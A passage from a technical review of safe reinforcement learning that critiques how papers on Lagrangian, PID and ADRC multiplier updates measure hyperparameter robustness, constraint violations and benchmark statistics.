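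The main ablation of α covers only one task, PointGoal. A larger α brings the cost within the limit faster but temporarily lowers the return. For its main results, *CSPO* uses α = 0.3 on four navigation tasks and 0.85 on five locomotion tasks. It also tests an adaptive rule that needs no such choice:

α = max(0, cost − d) / d, but never more than 1

With d = 25, a cost of 30 gives α = 0.2 and a cost of 50 or more gives α = 1. The adaptive rule corrects more weakly than a fixed α of 0.3 when the cost exceeds d by less than 7.5, and more strongly when it exceeds d by more than that. For a fixed α of 0.85, the threshold is 21.25.

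The adaptive rule kept to the limit about as well as the fixed values over five seeds on four navigation and four locomotion tasks, but it didn't consistently improve the return. (For the locomotion tasks, the fixed value is 0.85 in the text but 0.3 in the figure caption.) This comparison is better evidence of easy tuning than the sweep of starting values, because it suggests that a user could skip choosing α without losing much.

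### Whether the sweeps were equally hard

CSPO and PPO-Lagrangian appear to have been swept over the same values of the same two hyperparameters. The USL comparison instead sets a penalty factor, κ, against a learning rate. These have no common scale, so doubling κ from 5 to 10 isn't equivalent to doubling a learning rate.

The USL paper also judges the two methods differently, calling USL stable once κ is large enough but the Lagrangian methods unstable once their learning rate is too large. Both have a threshold between safe and unsafe settings, so how robust a method appears depends on which side of it most of the tested values fall. In the speed example, a sweep over κ = 1, 2 and 3 would make the exact penalty look sensitive, and a sweep over 5, 10 and 20 would make it look perfectly robust.

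CSPO's comparison has a different gap. CSPO has the same two multiplier hyperparameters as PPO-Lagrangian, plus α, the clipping bounds for w and a smoothing coefficient. A new coefficient can reduce sensitivity to the old ones because it controls some of the same behavior. A sweep that varies only the old ones will then show improved robustness, even if the user now has to tune α instead. Varying α and the multiplier learning rate together would test whether the sensitivity has moved to α.

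CSPO also has a tuning advantage in the main results because it uses a different α for each family of tasks, while PPO-Lagrangian uses the default multiplier settings on all nine tasks. On Hopper, CSPO has a return of 1,692 ± 70 and PPO-Lagrangian has 607 ± 475, both within the limit of 25. But Spoor and colleagues got 1,683 from PPO-Lagrangian at the same limit, with larger networks, a higher starting multiplier and longer training. The gap in *CSPO* may therefore reflect the baseline's settings more than a weakness of Lagrangian methods.

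Learning curves can show that a method collapses at one setting or that its cost never settles. They are poor evidence that a method is robust, because a robust method's results differ little between settings, and small differences are hard to see on a plot. On an axis from 0 to 100, final costs of 24 and 27 are 3% of the plot's height apart, and their shaded bands may overlap, but only 24 is within a limit of 25. A table of final return and cost at each setting, with the number of seeds and an interval, would let readers check for robustness.

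The number of seeds matters just as much. *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control* (2026) compares a new driving controller with PPO-Lagrangian, whose λ starts at 5, and runs a separate experiment to show that the baseline is sensitive to this starting value. Every learned model in the study uses the same random seed, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the starting value from chance. The paper attributes the instability to a growing λ that directly scales the policy gradient. That explanation wouldn't fit OmniSafe's version well, because it divides the combined signal by 1 + λ.

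Researchers also tend to find other people's methods more sensitive than their own, as happened with PPO-Lagrangian in the first FOCOPS paper. In the P3O paper, Zhang and colleagues report that the temperature in FOCOPS strongly affects its performance, while κ in P3O is easy to tune. *CSPO* lists P3O among the penalty methods that need carefully tuned factors. Some of these judgements may be right, since the tasks and implementations differ. But researchers know their own method best and have a strong incentive to choose a sensible range for it.

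A fairer design would fix the ranges before training, limit them to values a reasonable user might try, and give both methods the same number of settings. With 20 randomly drawn settings and five seeds per setting, each method would need 100 runs per task. The paper could then report the share of runs within the cost limit and the returns of both a typical setting and the best one.

### How long a violation lasts

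CSPO is designed mainly to correct violations faster. Final cost can't show whether it does, so *CSPO* adds three measures, each based on the average cost and return in an epoch. An epoch here is 20,000 steps, or 20 episodes of a navigation task.

- Violation frequency is the share of epochs with an average cost above the limit, counted after the first 30% of training.
- Time to safety is the number of epochs from the start of a violation until the cost is back within the limit.
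- Reward preservation is the return after recovery divided by the return before the violation.

Two hypothetical runs, A and B, both end with a cost of 24 and a return of 20, where the cost limit is 25. In the last 12 epochs, each has a cost of 27 in four epochs and 24 in the other eight, so both have a violation frequency of 33%. Run A exceeds the limit in four non-consecutive epochs, and its return stays at 20. Run B exceeds it in four consecutive epochs, and its return falls from 20 to 16 before it recovers. Time to safety is 1 for A and 4 for B, and reward preservation is 1.0 for A and 0.8 for B.

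The published results contain a real case of this kind. The table compares CSPO with PPO-Lagrangian on three tasks.

| Task | Final cost, CSPO / PPO-Lagrangian | Violations, CSPO / PPO-Lagrangian | Time to safety in epochs, CSPO / PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 24.5 / 24.3 | 122.6 / 122.0 | 5.2 / 14.0 |
| PointGoal | 23.7 / 22.0 | 66.4 / 111.6 | 3.1 / 7.1 |
| PointButton | 24.4 / 24.1 | 104.0 / 82.6 | 3.7 / 5.1 |

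On Ant, CSPO and PPO-Lagrangian have almost the same final cost and number of violations. The violation count must be the number of epochs above the limit, because 122 separate violations of 14 epochs each would take over 1,700 epochs and a run has only 500. CSPO therefore exceeds the limit in roughly 24 short stretches, and PPO-Lagrangian in roughly nine long ones. The difference in time to safety is about six times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. On PointButton, CSPO recovers faster but spends more epochs above the limit.

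These measures also have weaknesses. A method that settles exactly at the limit will exceed it in about half of all epochs, so violation frequency favours cautious methods. Reward preservation is unreliable when returns are close to zero or negative. A return that falls from −0.5 to −1.0 gives a ratio of 2, which looks like an improvement. On CarButton, where CSPO's return is only 0.70, its reward preservation is 1.005, with an SD of 0.347 across seeds.

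Violation frequency also leaves out the first 150 epochs, when the starting value of λ should matter most. *CSPO* doesn't report the three measures for its sweeps, where they could have quantified the faster recovery that the plots appear to show.

### Consecutive unsafe steps

Violations within an episode can also differ in length. Two robots may each spend 24 of 1,000 steps in hazards, one by passing through 24 hazards for a step each and the other by staying in one hazard for 24 steps. If every unsafe step adds 1 to the cost, both robots have the same cost, but the second may be in much greater danger, for example if the hazard is a heat source.

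*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) measures this with the expected maximum consecutive cost steps, or EMCC. The calculation divides the longest unbroken stretch of unsafe steps in each episode by the episode's length, which gives 0.001 for the first robot and 0.024 for the second. It then takes the highest value in each batch of episodes collected between updates and averages the highest 10% of these batch values, separately for each third of training.

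On the hardest level of Circle2D, a small navigation task that Eckel and colleagues designed, CPO and a method called WCSAC both had unsafe interactions in about 11% of steps throughout training. In the last third of training, CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50. WCSAC's worst violations therefore lasted for half an episode, even though the two methods had similar overall cost rates. These are averages over only three seeds.

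A low EMCC doesn't mean that the final policy is safe. On three of the four Circle2D levels, TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest EMCC late in training because it took the shortest route, through the forbidden region. Its final cost was about 9, against a limit of 5. Eckel and colleagues therefore recommend reading EMCC together with the cost curve.

The batch size also affects the measure. On Circle2D, CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian collect ten episodes per batch, while WCSAC collects one. The highest 10% of batch values therefore reflects roughly the worst 1% of episodes for the first two methods but the worst 10% for WCSAC. This makes CPO look worse by comparison, so its advantage over WCSAC is probably larger than the reported figures show.

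## Multiplier updates borrowed from control engineering: PID and ADRC

The slow multiplier response that CSPO corrects is a familiar problem in control engineering. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) applies the usual remedy, PID control, to the multiplier update.

A controller measures a quantity, compares it with a target and adjusts an input to close the gap, as a thermostat does with a boiler. In a Lagrangian method, the quantity is the cost, the target is the cost limit and the input is λ. The basic update sets λ in proportion to the running total of past excesses over the limit, which engineers call integral control.

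### Why integral control oscillates

λ peaks only when the cost has fallen to the limit, so it lags the cost by a quarter of a cycle. Stooke and colleagues show this lag in training on DoggoButton1, where a four-legged robot with 12 joints has to press buttons.

Their PID update adds a term for the current excess (proportional) and one for the trend (derivative):

λ = max(0, K_P × excess + K_I × total excess + K_D × rise in cost)

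The excess is cost − d, and the total is the running sum of the excess, which can't go below zero. The rise is the increase in cost since an earlier update, or zero if the cost has fallen. The weights K_P, K_I and K_D are called gains. With K_P and K_D at zero, the rule is the basic update with K_I as its learning rate. With only K_D at zero, the rule is called PI control.

An invented example shows the difference. An agent's cost changes by 10 × (1 − λ) at each update, so the cost holds steady at λ = 1. The cost starts at 45, the limit is 25, and the integral part of λ starts at 1. K_I is 0.02, and the PI rule also has K_P = 0.05.

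| Update | Cost, basic | λ, basic | Cost, PI | λ, PI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.0 | 1.40 | 45.0 | 2.40 |
| 2 | 41.0 | 1.72 | 31.0 | 1.82 |
| 3 | 33.8 | 1.90 | 22.8 | 1.37 |
| 4 | 24.8 | 1.89 | 19.1 | 1.07 |
| 5 | 15.9 | 1.71 | 18.5 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 8.8 | 1.39 | 19.5 | 0.84 |
| 7 | 4.9 | 0.99 | 21.1 | 0.84 |
| 11 | 25.5 | 0.11 | 25.2 | 0.98 |
| 14 | 45.1 | 1.03 | 25.4 | 1.01 |

Under the basic update, the cost falls to the limit of 25 at update 4, but λ is still 1.89 and pushes the cost down by another 9. The cost rises past the limit at update 11, when λ is almost zero, and is back at 45 by update 14. Under the PI rule, the proportional term immediately adds 1.0 to λ. This term turns negative once the cost is below the limit, so λ drops early and the cost settles near the limit.

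The integral term is still necessary. With the proportional term alone (K_P = 0.05), λ would reach the required value of 1 only when the cost was 20 above the limit, so the cost would stay at 45 permanently.

Real agents usually swing less than this one, because the curvature of the return and the cost damps the motion. In an analysis from 1988 that Stooke and colleagues extend, the policy's weights x move like a mass on a spring:

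x″ + A x′ + α g ∇g = 0

Here g is the excess, ∇g is its gradient, α is the multiplier's learning rate, and A is the damping, which depends on the curvature. A proportional term of strength b changes A to A + b ∇g∇gᵀ. The added matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so it never reduces the damping.

The derivative term can raise λ before a violation. With K_D = 0.05, a rise in cost from 15 to 20 adds 0.25 to λ while the cost is still under the limit of 25. Stooke and colleagues tested this by raising the limit from 10 to 35 partway through training on PointGoal1. With the derivative term, the cost rose more gradually and overshot less. They warn that the term may cause instability. Since the difference between two noisy costs is even noisier, they smooth it and compare costs 15 updates apart.

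### The 2020 sweep of the integral gain

Stooke and colleagues swept K_I over several orders of magnitude with K_P set to 0, 0.25 and 1. They used four Safety Gym tasks with cost limits from 25 to 200 and averaged four runs per setting. Their main measure is the sum of excess cost over all of training, where updates within the limit count as zero.

With K_P = 0, a higher K_I made the cost oscillations smaller and faster until they disappeared, but very high values reduced the return. An experiment on DoggoButton1 suggests why the return fell. At K_I = 0.1, the weight on the cost signal, λ/(1 + λ), kept jumping between its extremes, so in many updates the agent learned almost nothing about reward. PI control with K_I = 0.001 kept the weight fairly steady and the return high.

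On DoggoGoal2, adding the proportional term reduced most oscillations to noise level for K_I above 0.0001, while returns stayed relatively high for K_I below 0.1. K_I was therefore usable across about three orders of magnitude. On all four tasks, PI control had less total excess than the basic update for K_I below 0.1. Above that value, the fast integral term dominated and K_P made little difference.

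From these results, Stooke and colleagues claim greater robustness to hyperparameters. The claim is well supported for K_I, because the same pattern appears on four tasks with three different robots. An agent that never moves would score well on total excess alone, but they also plot total excess against final return on DoggoGoal2, where PI control reached combinations of high return and low excess that the basic update did not. The plots show averages over four runs, so they reveal little about how often a single run fails. The sweep also includes only two non-zero values of K_P, a factor of four apart, so it can't show how carefully a user has to choose K_P.

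### One gain setting on four tasks

Spoor and colleagues compared the basic update with a PID update in the October 2025 version of their study, using four navigation tasks, a limit of 25 and six seeds. They reported the percentage of training steps in violation after a method first reached the limit.

| Task | Basic update | PID update |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 44.7% | 17.3% |
| Button | 24.4% | 26.6% |
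| Push | 20.8% | 2.2% |
| Goal | 47.3% | never reached the limit |

The violation rate is measured only once a method reaches the limit. PID never reaches it on Goal, its worst task, so it has no figure there. On the other three tasks, PID looks better on two and about equal on the third, and the average violation rate is 15% for PID and 30% for the basic update. If Goal counts as 100% for PID, the averages over all four tasks are 37% for PID and 34% for the basic update.

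Six seeds are enough to detect only large differences. If each percentage is a mean over seeds, the gap on Circle is statistically significant at the 95% level only if the standard deviation across seeds is below about 21 percentage points. The threshold is 14 points on Push and 2 on Button.

The gains weaken the comparison more than the number of seeds does. Spoor and colleagues set K_P and K_I to 0.0001 and K_D to zero, so this was PI control. With these gains, a cost 20 above the limit adds 0.002 to the integral part of λ at each update. At that rate, raising λ by 1 would take 500 updates, or 10 million steps at 20,000 steps per update. The basic update, even with Adam, would add about 0.035 each time. The PI multiplier could easily be too slow to bring the cost on Goal down to 25. In the March 2026 table, PID's cost on Goal was about 27 at a limit of 10 and 31 at a limit of 25, so the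 limit seems to have had little effect.

The proportional term was also too weak to damp oscillations. Since K_P equals K_I, it contributes no more than a single update of the integral term. In the 2020 sweep, K_P was 250 or 1,000 times K_I when K_I was 0.001. So this test compares a fast integral controller with a slow one, and we can learn little from it about the proportional term that Stooke and colleagues added. The low figure on Push might even come from half of a very slow oscillation, in which λ rose too high and needed millions of steps to come down.

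Spoor and colleagues found that λ moved much more steadily under PID on all four tasks, but the cost was unstable near the limit under both rules. They conclude that PID requires tuning the gains instead of the multiplier. Testing one gain setting can't show how sensitive PID is to its gains, but the result on Goal shows that small gains don't always work.

*Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID and the basic update with TRPO, even after considerable tuning. On its Car Goal task, both had the same task score during training. PID had a lower mean cost (13.72 vs. 16.65), but the cost that only 1% of episodes exceeded was higher (83 vs. 64).

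### Estimating the disturbance

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, January 2026) proposed a more elaborate controller, active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). It treats everything other than λ that moves the cost as a single disturbance, estimates it from recent costs, and adjusts λ to cancel it.

ADRC also replaces the fixed target d with a moving one, r, which starts at the current cost and approaches d smoothly. If the cost starts at 65 and is neither rising nor falling, the target after t updates is

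r = 25 + 40 × (1 + c_r t) × e^(−c_r t)

where c_r sets the speed. With c_r = 0.1, the target is about 54 after 10 updates, 41 after 20 and 27 after 50. Early in training, ADRC therefore penalises the agent only for falling behind this schedule.

Substituting the disturbance estimate into the control rule gives a PID update around r, minus a small correction for the target's own acceleration. Its gains are:

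- K_P = k_ap + ω k_ad
- K_I = ω k_ap
- K_D = k_ad + ω

The user chooses k_ap and k_ad, and the program calculates ω, the speed of the disturbance estimate, from a lower bound that guarantees stability in a simplified model of training.

Zhang and colleagues compared the three updates on 12 tasks with four learning algorithms and five seeds. These are the results for PPO on RacecarGoal, where a model racing car has to reach a goal under a cost limit of 25. The ± figures are presumably standard deviations over seeds.

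| Update | Violation rate | Violation magnitude | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 80.87 ± 19.17% | 31.18 ± 18.99 | 54.24 ± 21.01 |
| PID | 72.30 ± 24.96% | 27.11 ± 15.58 | 49.02 ± 18.75 |
| ADRC | 47.08 ± 21.58% | 12.31 ± 9.34 | 30.12 ± 12.74 |

All three measures cover all of training, so they don't describe the final agent. The violation rate is the share of episodes with a cost above 25. The paper defines the magnitude as the average excess among those episodes, but its numbers don't fit this definition. In one run of the basic update, the rate is 84.35%, the magnitude 30.16 and the average cost 53.38. If the magnitude covered only the violating episodes, the average cost could be at most 25 + 0.8435 × 30.16 = 50.4. The magnitude must therefore be an average over all episodes, so it falls automatically when the violation rate falls.

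On this task alone, the difference in violation rate between PID and ADRC is 25 points with a standard error of 15, so it could be due to chance. But with PPO, ADRC has a lower violation rate than PID on all 12 tasks, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. The advantage is less consistent with DDPG, which learns from stored experience. On CarCircle, for example, DDPG's violation rate is 51.50% with ADRC and 39.77% with PID.

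Some of ADRC's improvement comes from keeping cost well below the limit. On the Hopper velocity task, TRPO with ADRC violated the limit in only 0.93% of training episodes, compared with 39.33% for PID. Its average cost was 12.02, less than half the limit, and its average return was 1,081, compared with 1,448 for PID. By the end of training, ADRC had the higher return, 1,384 compared with 1,038 for PID, so its caution did not lower the final return on this task.

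ADRC may simply be a PID controller with much larger gains than the PID baseline. The baseline has K_P = 0.1, K_I = 0.01 and K_D = 0.01. ADRC uses k_ap = 0.1 and k_ad = 0.01, and one part of the lower bound on ω is (L₁ − k_ap)/k_ad, where L₁ measures how strongly the disturbance depends on the cost. If L₁ is 1, ω has to be at least 90. At ω = 90, the equivalent PID gains are K_P = 1, K_I = 9 and K_D = 90, which are 10, 900 and 9,000 times the baseline's. The estimate of L₁ is the largest ratio so far between two noisy differences in cost, so two nearly equal costs in a row can make it very large, and it never decreases. A fair test of the disturbance estimate would need a PID baseline with gains of similar size.

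### Sweeps with one run per setting

Zhang and colleagues swept c_r, k_ap and k_ad to test ADRC's robustness. The ranges below are for RacecarGoal, with PID's result in brackets.

| Parameter | Values | Algorithm | Violation rate | Magnitude | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c_r | 0.05 to 0.25 | PPO | 33–63% (79%) | 3.9–13.4 (23.9) | 21–34 (46) |
| c_r | 0.05 to 0.25 | TRPO | 29–41% (45%) | 3.4–6.7 (7.0) | 19–24 (26) |
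| k_ap | 0.01, 0.1, 1 | PPO | 20–70% (79%) | 2.5–18.6 (23.9) | 15–40 (46) |
| k_ad | 0.01, 0.1, 1 | TRPO | 29–39% (45%) | 5.8–9.1 (7.0) | 20–24 (26) |

They conclude that every tested value beats the baselines. On this task, that is true for the violation rate and the average cost, but not for every magnitude. It is not true on CarPush, where the car has to push a box. There, with PPO and k_ap = 1, ADRC had a violation rate of 86%, compared with 67% for PID and 46% for the basic update.

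A method can beat a baseline at every setting and still be sensitive to its hyperparameters. On RacecarGoal, raising k_ap from 0.01 to 1 more than tripled the violation rate and increased the average cost from 15, which is below the limit, to 40, which is above it.

Each setting in the sweep tables was almost certainly run only once. The tables have no ± figures, and every violation rate in them ends in 0, 3, 5 or 8. A run has 4,000 episodes, so the violation rate of a single run is a multiple of 0.025%, which always ends in one of those digits when rounded to two decimals. Averages over five runs would end in other digits as well, as they do in the main results.

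The sweep of c_r used one run per setting, so it can't separate the effect of c_r from random variation between runs. In the main results, ADRC's violation rate with PPO has a mean of 47% and an SD of about 22 percentage points, and all five violation rates in the sweep lie within one SD of that mean. The same is true for TRPO.

The tables also contain copying errors. An appendix lists two of TRPO's RacecarGoal results again as PPO's. Two ablations have their labels swapped between the main text and the appendix, so readers can't tell which part of ADRC contributed more. In the main comparison of learning algorithms, nine of the twelve CarPush rows match CarGoal rows in the appendix, some with PID and the basic update swapped.

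The paper uses another sweep to argue that PID is highly sensitive to its derivative gain. On CarPush, PID's average cost rose from 35 to 121 when K_D was lowered from 0.01 to 0.001. The derivative term seems too small to account for this increase, and a single run that went wrong is a likelier explanation. When cost rises by 30, the derivative term adds 0.3 to λ at the higher gain and 0.03 at the lower one, while the proportional term adds 2 when cost exceeds the limit by 20.

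### Whether a new controller removes a hyperparameter

The basic update needs little more than a starting value and a learning rate. OmniSafe's PID version has ten settings besides the cost limit: three gains, a delay, two smoothing factors, two switches for normalisation, a cap on the penalty and the starting value. OmniSafe's documentation describes PID as more stable than the basic update, which can be true despite the extra settings. PID can also be easier to use if the same ten values work on every task.

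The published gains suggest that the field hasn't found such values.

| Study | K_P | K_I | K_D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stooke and colleagues, sweep | 0, 0.25, 1 | wide range, including 0.001 and 0.1 | 0 |
| *Saute RL*, Car Goal | 0.1 | 0.01 | not given |
| Spoor and colleagues | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| Zhang and colleagues, PID baseline | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The non-zero values of K_P differ by a factor of 10,000. Some of this may reflect different scales of reward and cost. If every reward is ten times as large, λ and all the gains have to be ten times as large for training to proceed in the same way. Stooke and colleagues rescaled the gradient in the PID paper to remove this dependence, and Spoor and colleagues later used the same rescaling in their sweep of fixed multipliers. When Stooke and colleagues multiplied the rewards on PointGoal1 by 0.1, 1 and 10, the training curves with rescaling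 were nearly identical. The rescaling adds one hyperparameter, a smoothing factor. The gains still depend on the scale of the cost, because a cost ten times as large also makes the excess ten times as large.

The case for ADRC is weaker because, although it calculates ω automatically, the user still chooses k_ap, k_ad and c_r, three parameters in place of PID's three gains. To show that ADRC's parameters need less tuning, a study would have to tune each method on a few tasks, keep those values fixed on other tasks, and compare how much return and constraint satisfaction each method loses relative to retuning.

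The same question applies to methods that adjust step sizes during training. The adaptive primal-dual method of Chen and co-authors (2024) makes the learning rate depend on the current multiplier, λ. The user no longer has to find one rate that suits both light and heavy penalties, but must choose how the rate depends on λ. *Meta SAC-Lag* (2024) tunes safety-related hyperparameters with metagradients, which measure how a small change in a hyperparameter would affect the agent after its next update. This adds another objective and another learning rate. The method also adjusts the safety threshold itself, so its agent solves a different problem from one trained under a fixed cost limit. A reader interpreting its return therefore also needs to check whether the agent meets the limit the designer wants.

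## Benchmark tables at default settings and with tuned baselines

Most readers compare methods using benchmark tables, which usually report each method at a single setting. The most widely used tables come from Safety-Gymnasium and OmniSafe, two projects from the same research group, and both use shared defaults.

For Safety-Gymnasium, Ji and colleagues used the same multiplier settings, including the learning rate of 0.035, and the same cost limit of 25 for three Lagrangian methods: PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and RCPO. The networks' hidden layers had 64 units, except for the more complex robots Ant and Doggo, where they had 256. They set FOCOPS's temperature to 1.5, the value that did best on speed-limit tasks in the FOCOPS paper's sweep.

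Their main table lists the mean return and mean cost of nine single-agent methods on 46 tasks, with no measure of spread. Its caption mentions 10 evaluation iterations and several seeds. A companion table's caption has the phrase "over 3 seeds", which could mean exactly three seeds or more than three.

### Feasibility first, return second

Comparing returns only among methods within the cost limit often changes which one ranks first, as the table below shows for four navigation tasks. The table gives mean costs in brackets and leaves out plain PPO, which ignores cost. CPPO-PID is PPO with a PID multiplier update.

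| Task | Highest return | Highest return within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| CarCircle1 | RCPO, 37.78 (77.77) | PPO-Lagrangian, 17.91 (20.62) |
| AntCircle1 | PPO-Lagrangian, 74.31 (63.90) | CUP, 56.77 (20.50) |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian, 7.13 (32.31) | CPPO-PID, −0.12 (20.88) |
| RacecarGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian, 13.40 (19.20) | TRPO-Lagrangian, 13.40 (19.20) |

On CarCircle1, PPO-Lagrangian is the only method whose mean cost is within the limit, but it ranks seventh of eight by return. On seven of the eight tasks with the Car robot, including this one, the method with the highest return exceeds the cost limit.

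The result is closer on AntCircle1, where CUP wins as the only feasible method, but RCPO has a return of 59.42 at a cost of 26.00, and TRPO-Lagrangian has 61.02 at 26.30. Both might be excluded because of noise, but readers can't check this without a ±. The best feasible method in a table also isn't necessarily useful. On PointButton1, CPPO-PID wins under the rule but hardly does the task. It keeps its cost down, but its return is negative and the lowest of the eight methods.

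The text accompanying a table can also describe the results more favorably than the entries support. Ji and colleagues write that all the safe methods keep their average cost within the limit on the velocity tasks, but four of the 48 entries exceed it, including TRPO-Lagrangian on Humanoid, with an average cost of 59.85.

On CarCircle1, plain PPO returns only 21.92, much less than RCPO, although PPO is unconstrained and could drive the same way. Its settings or implementation must be limiting its return. As in the FOCOPS tables, a weak PPO inflates the other methods' normalised returns. In Ji and colleagues' normalised table, for example, RCPO scores 5.30 on PointPush1, where PPO learned little.

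OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* page has results for some of the same tasks at the same cost limit. On PointButton1, PPO-Lagrangian is the only one of the same eight methods that keeps within the limit, with a return of 4.60 at a cost of 20.80. CPPO-PID, the winner in the other table, exceeds the limit here with a cost of 29.42.

A few of OmniSafe's entries have a cost of exactly 25.00 ± 0.00. *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) explains that these methods end an episode once the cost passes the permitted range, so the figure means that every evaluation episode was cut off, not that the method controlled cost perfectly. One of these methods, PPOEarlyTerminated, has the highest return of any constrained method on CarButton1, 4.47, but it shouldn't count as feasible if the robot can't be switched off mid-task.

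### What stands after the ± in OmniSafe's tables

OmniSafe's first table covers unconstrained methods. According to its caption, the figures are means and standard deviations from 10 evaluation iterations over multiple seeds. The benchmark script lists five seeds. Neither the caption nor the script explains how the five runs and ten iterations are combined into one standard deviation, but readers can infer a likely method from the numbers.

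If an iteration is one episode, each mean covers 50 episodes. When episode costs are whole numbers, a mean over 50 of them is a multiple of 0.02, so its second decimal is even. For the four unconstrained methods and the first eight constrained ones, all 96 costs on navigation tasks have an even second decimal. (This also suggests that each unsafe step cost 1 in these experiments, whatever the robot's depth in the hazard.)

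The SD could then be taken over the five run means or all 50 episodes. On PointGoal2, a PPO variant called PPOSimmerPID has a cost of 12.36 ± 43.39, which rules out the run means, at least for that column. For n non-negative values with a given mean, the SD is largest when all but one are zero, and it then equals the mean times √n. The maximum is 12.36 × √5 = 27.6 for five run means and 39.1 for ten values, such as one average per iteration. An SD of 43.39 requires at least 13 values, so it almost certainly comes from pooling the episodes.

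Other columns don't fit this explanation. CPPO-PID has a cost of 23.50 ± 1.22 on CarGoal2. If a robot entered hazards at random, one step at a time, episode costs with a mean of 23.5 would have an SD of about 4.8. Real unsafe steps come in clusters, which makes the SD larger. An SD of 1.22 is therefore plausible for ten-episode averages but not for single episodes.

The unconstrained methods show the same split. On PointGoal1, PPO has a cost of 55.72 ± 35.55 and TRPO has 45.88 ± 11.27, and PPO's SD is more than twice TRPO's on all eight navigation tasks. Averaging ten similar episodes divides their SD by √10, which would turn 35.55 into 11.2. Judging by these numbers, PPO's column probably shows the spread across episodes and TRPO's the spread across runs. The threefold difference in SD on PointGoal1 therefore may not mean that TRPO is more consistent, since the different calculations alone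 could produce it.

### How pooling changes the SD

Two invented methods, each with three runs of four episodes, show the difference. Both have a mean cost of 25.

| Method | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | SD of the run means | SD of all 12 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 20, 60 | 0, 10, 30, 60 | 0, 0, 40, 80 | 5.0 | 28.8 |
| B | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 45, 45, 45, 45 | 20.0 | 17.1 |

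Method A produces three similar agents whose results vary widely from episode to episode. Method B produces agents that are each consistent across episodes, but one exceeds the limit every time. B's SD of the run means is four times A's, but its pooled SD is lower.

With n as the divisor, the pooled variance is the average variance within runs plus the variance of the run means. Differences between runs account for 2% of the pooled variance for A and all of it for B. A reader can't tell which case applies from the pooled figure alone.

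When runs differ, pooling also makes the mean look more certain than it is. For B, dividing the pooled SD by √12 gives an SE of 4.9. But the 12 episodes come from only three trained agents, so the correct SE is 20/√3, or 11.5.

PPO-Lagrangian's winning entry on PointButton1 has a ± of 35.78, which appears to be a pooled standard deviation. Treating all 50 episodes as independent gives a standard error of 5.1 and a 95% interval of about 10.6 to 31.0. That interval includes the limit of 25, and differences between runs would widen it.

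### Removing the most expensive episodes

OmniSafe's *Case Study* plots the returns and costs of all training episodes for several methods, with five seeds each. It compares the methods' largest violations and finds that adding a PID multiplier to PPO-Lagrangian markedly reduces them. But according to the captions, the plots leave out data points beyond three standard deviations.

In a normal distribution, this rule would remove about 1 point in 370. Costs aren't normally distributed, and the rule removes the points needed to compare extremes. Suppose an agent has a cost of 20 in 990 episodes and 500 in the other ten. The mean is 24.8 and the SD is 47.8, so the cut-off is about 168. The rule removes all ten high-cost episodes, and the agent appears to have a constant cost of 20.

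The filter would still remove the bad episodes if their costs were higher, because the SD would rise in proportion. When episodes have only two possible costs, the filter removes those with the higher cost whenever they make up fewer than 10% of episodes, however high that cost is.

The plots still show ordinary swings around the limit, where PID's advantage may be real, but they can't show that any method avoids rare, extreme violations. If OmniSafe applied the filter to each method separately, the cut-off would be higher for the more variable methods, so the largest violation in a plot would partly reflect the filter. A plot on a logarithmic scale, or a table of the highest costs, would keep the extreme episodes without making the rest hard to read.

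### Searching for each baseline's settings

In *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Günster, Liu and colleagues (2024) searched for hyperparameter settings on each task instead of using shared defaults. Their method, D-ATACOM, uses a model of the robot's motion to convert each proposed action into one that keeps predicted future violations under a threshold. They compared it with four safe baselines on three tasks: balancing a pole on a moving cart, steering one robot around another, and hitting a puck in air hockey. The search used ten seeds per setting, and the final results used 25.

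LagSAC in the table below is SAC with a Lagrange multiplier. The cost here measures how far the agent breaks the constraints, so these limits aren't comparable with Safety-Gymnasium's cost limit of 25.

| Hyperparameter | PPO-Lagrangian and RCPO | LagSAC | WCSAC | D-ATACOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 3 values | 3 values | 3 values | 3 values |
| Cost limit, pole task | fixed at 5 | 4 values | 4 values | 4 values |
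| Cost limit, other tasks | fixed at 0 | 2 values | 2 values | 2 values |
| Cost damping | not used | 2 values | 2 values | not used |
| Accepted risk | not used | not used | 3 values | 3 values |

The search was therefore less equal than the phrase "tuned baselines" suggests. For PPO-Lagrangian and RCPO, it covered only three learning rates, and the multiplier learning rate stayed at the familiar 0.035. Even so, the best learning rate for PPO-Lagrangian was 0.0001 on two tasks and 0.001 on air hockey. A single default would probably have suited at least one task badly, although the differences in results between rates were sometimes small.

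The cost limit had the most surprising effect. On the pole task, D-ATACOM with a limit of 0.1 or 5 learned to balance the pole at the starting point and never moved towards the goal. Günster and colleagues conclude that too low a limit can reduce performance without making the agent safer. This happens because D-ATACOM keeps lowering its threshold as long as the measured cost stays above the limit. If the limit can't be met, the threshold approaches zero and rules out almost any useful movement. WCSAC responds to an impossible limit by raising its multiplier, which did less harm.

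Günster and colleagues therefore trained D-ATACOM with a cost limit of 40 on this task and all the baselines with a limit of 5. A shared limit of 5 would have made their method look useless, but with different limits the methods formally solved different problems. Such a comparison can still be fair if researchers judge every agent by its measured cost. But Günster and colleagues chose the settings with the best trade-off between performance and safety without giving a numerical rule, so another researcher might have chosen different settings from the same curves.

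### What defaults and tuning each let a reader conclude

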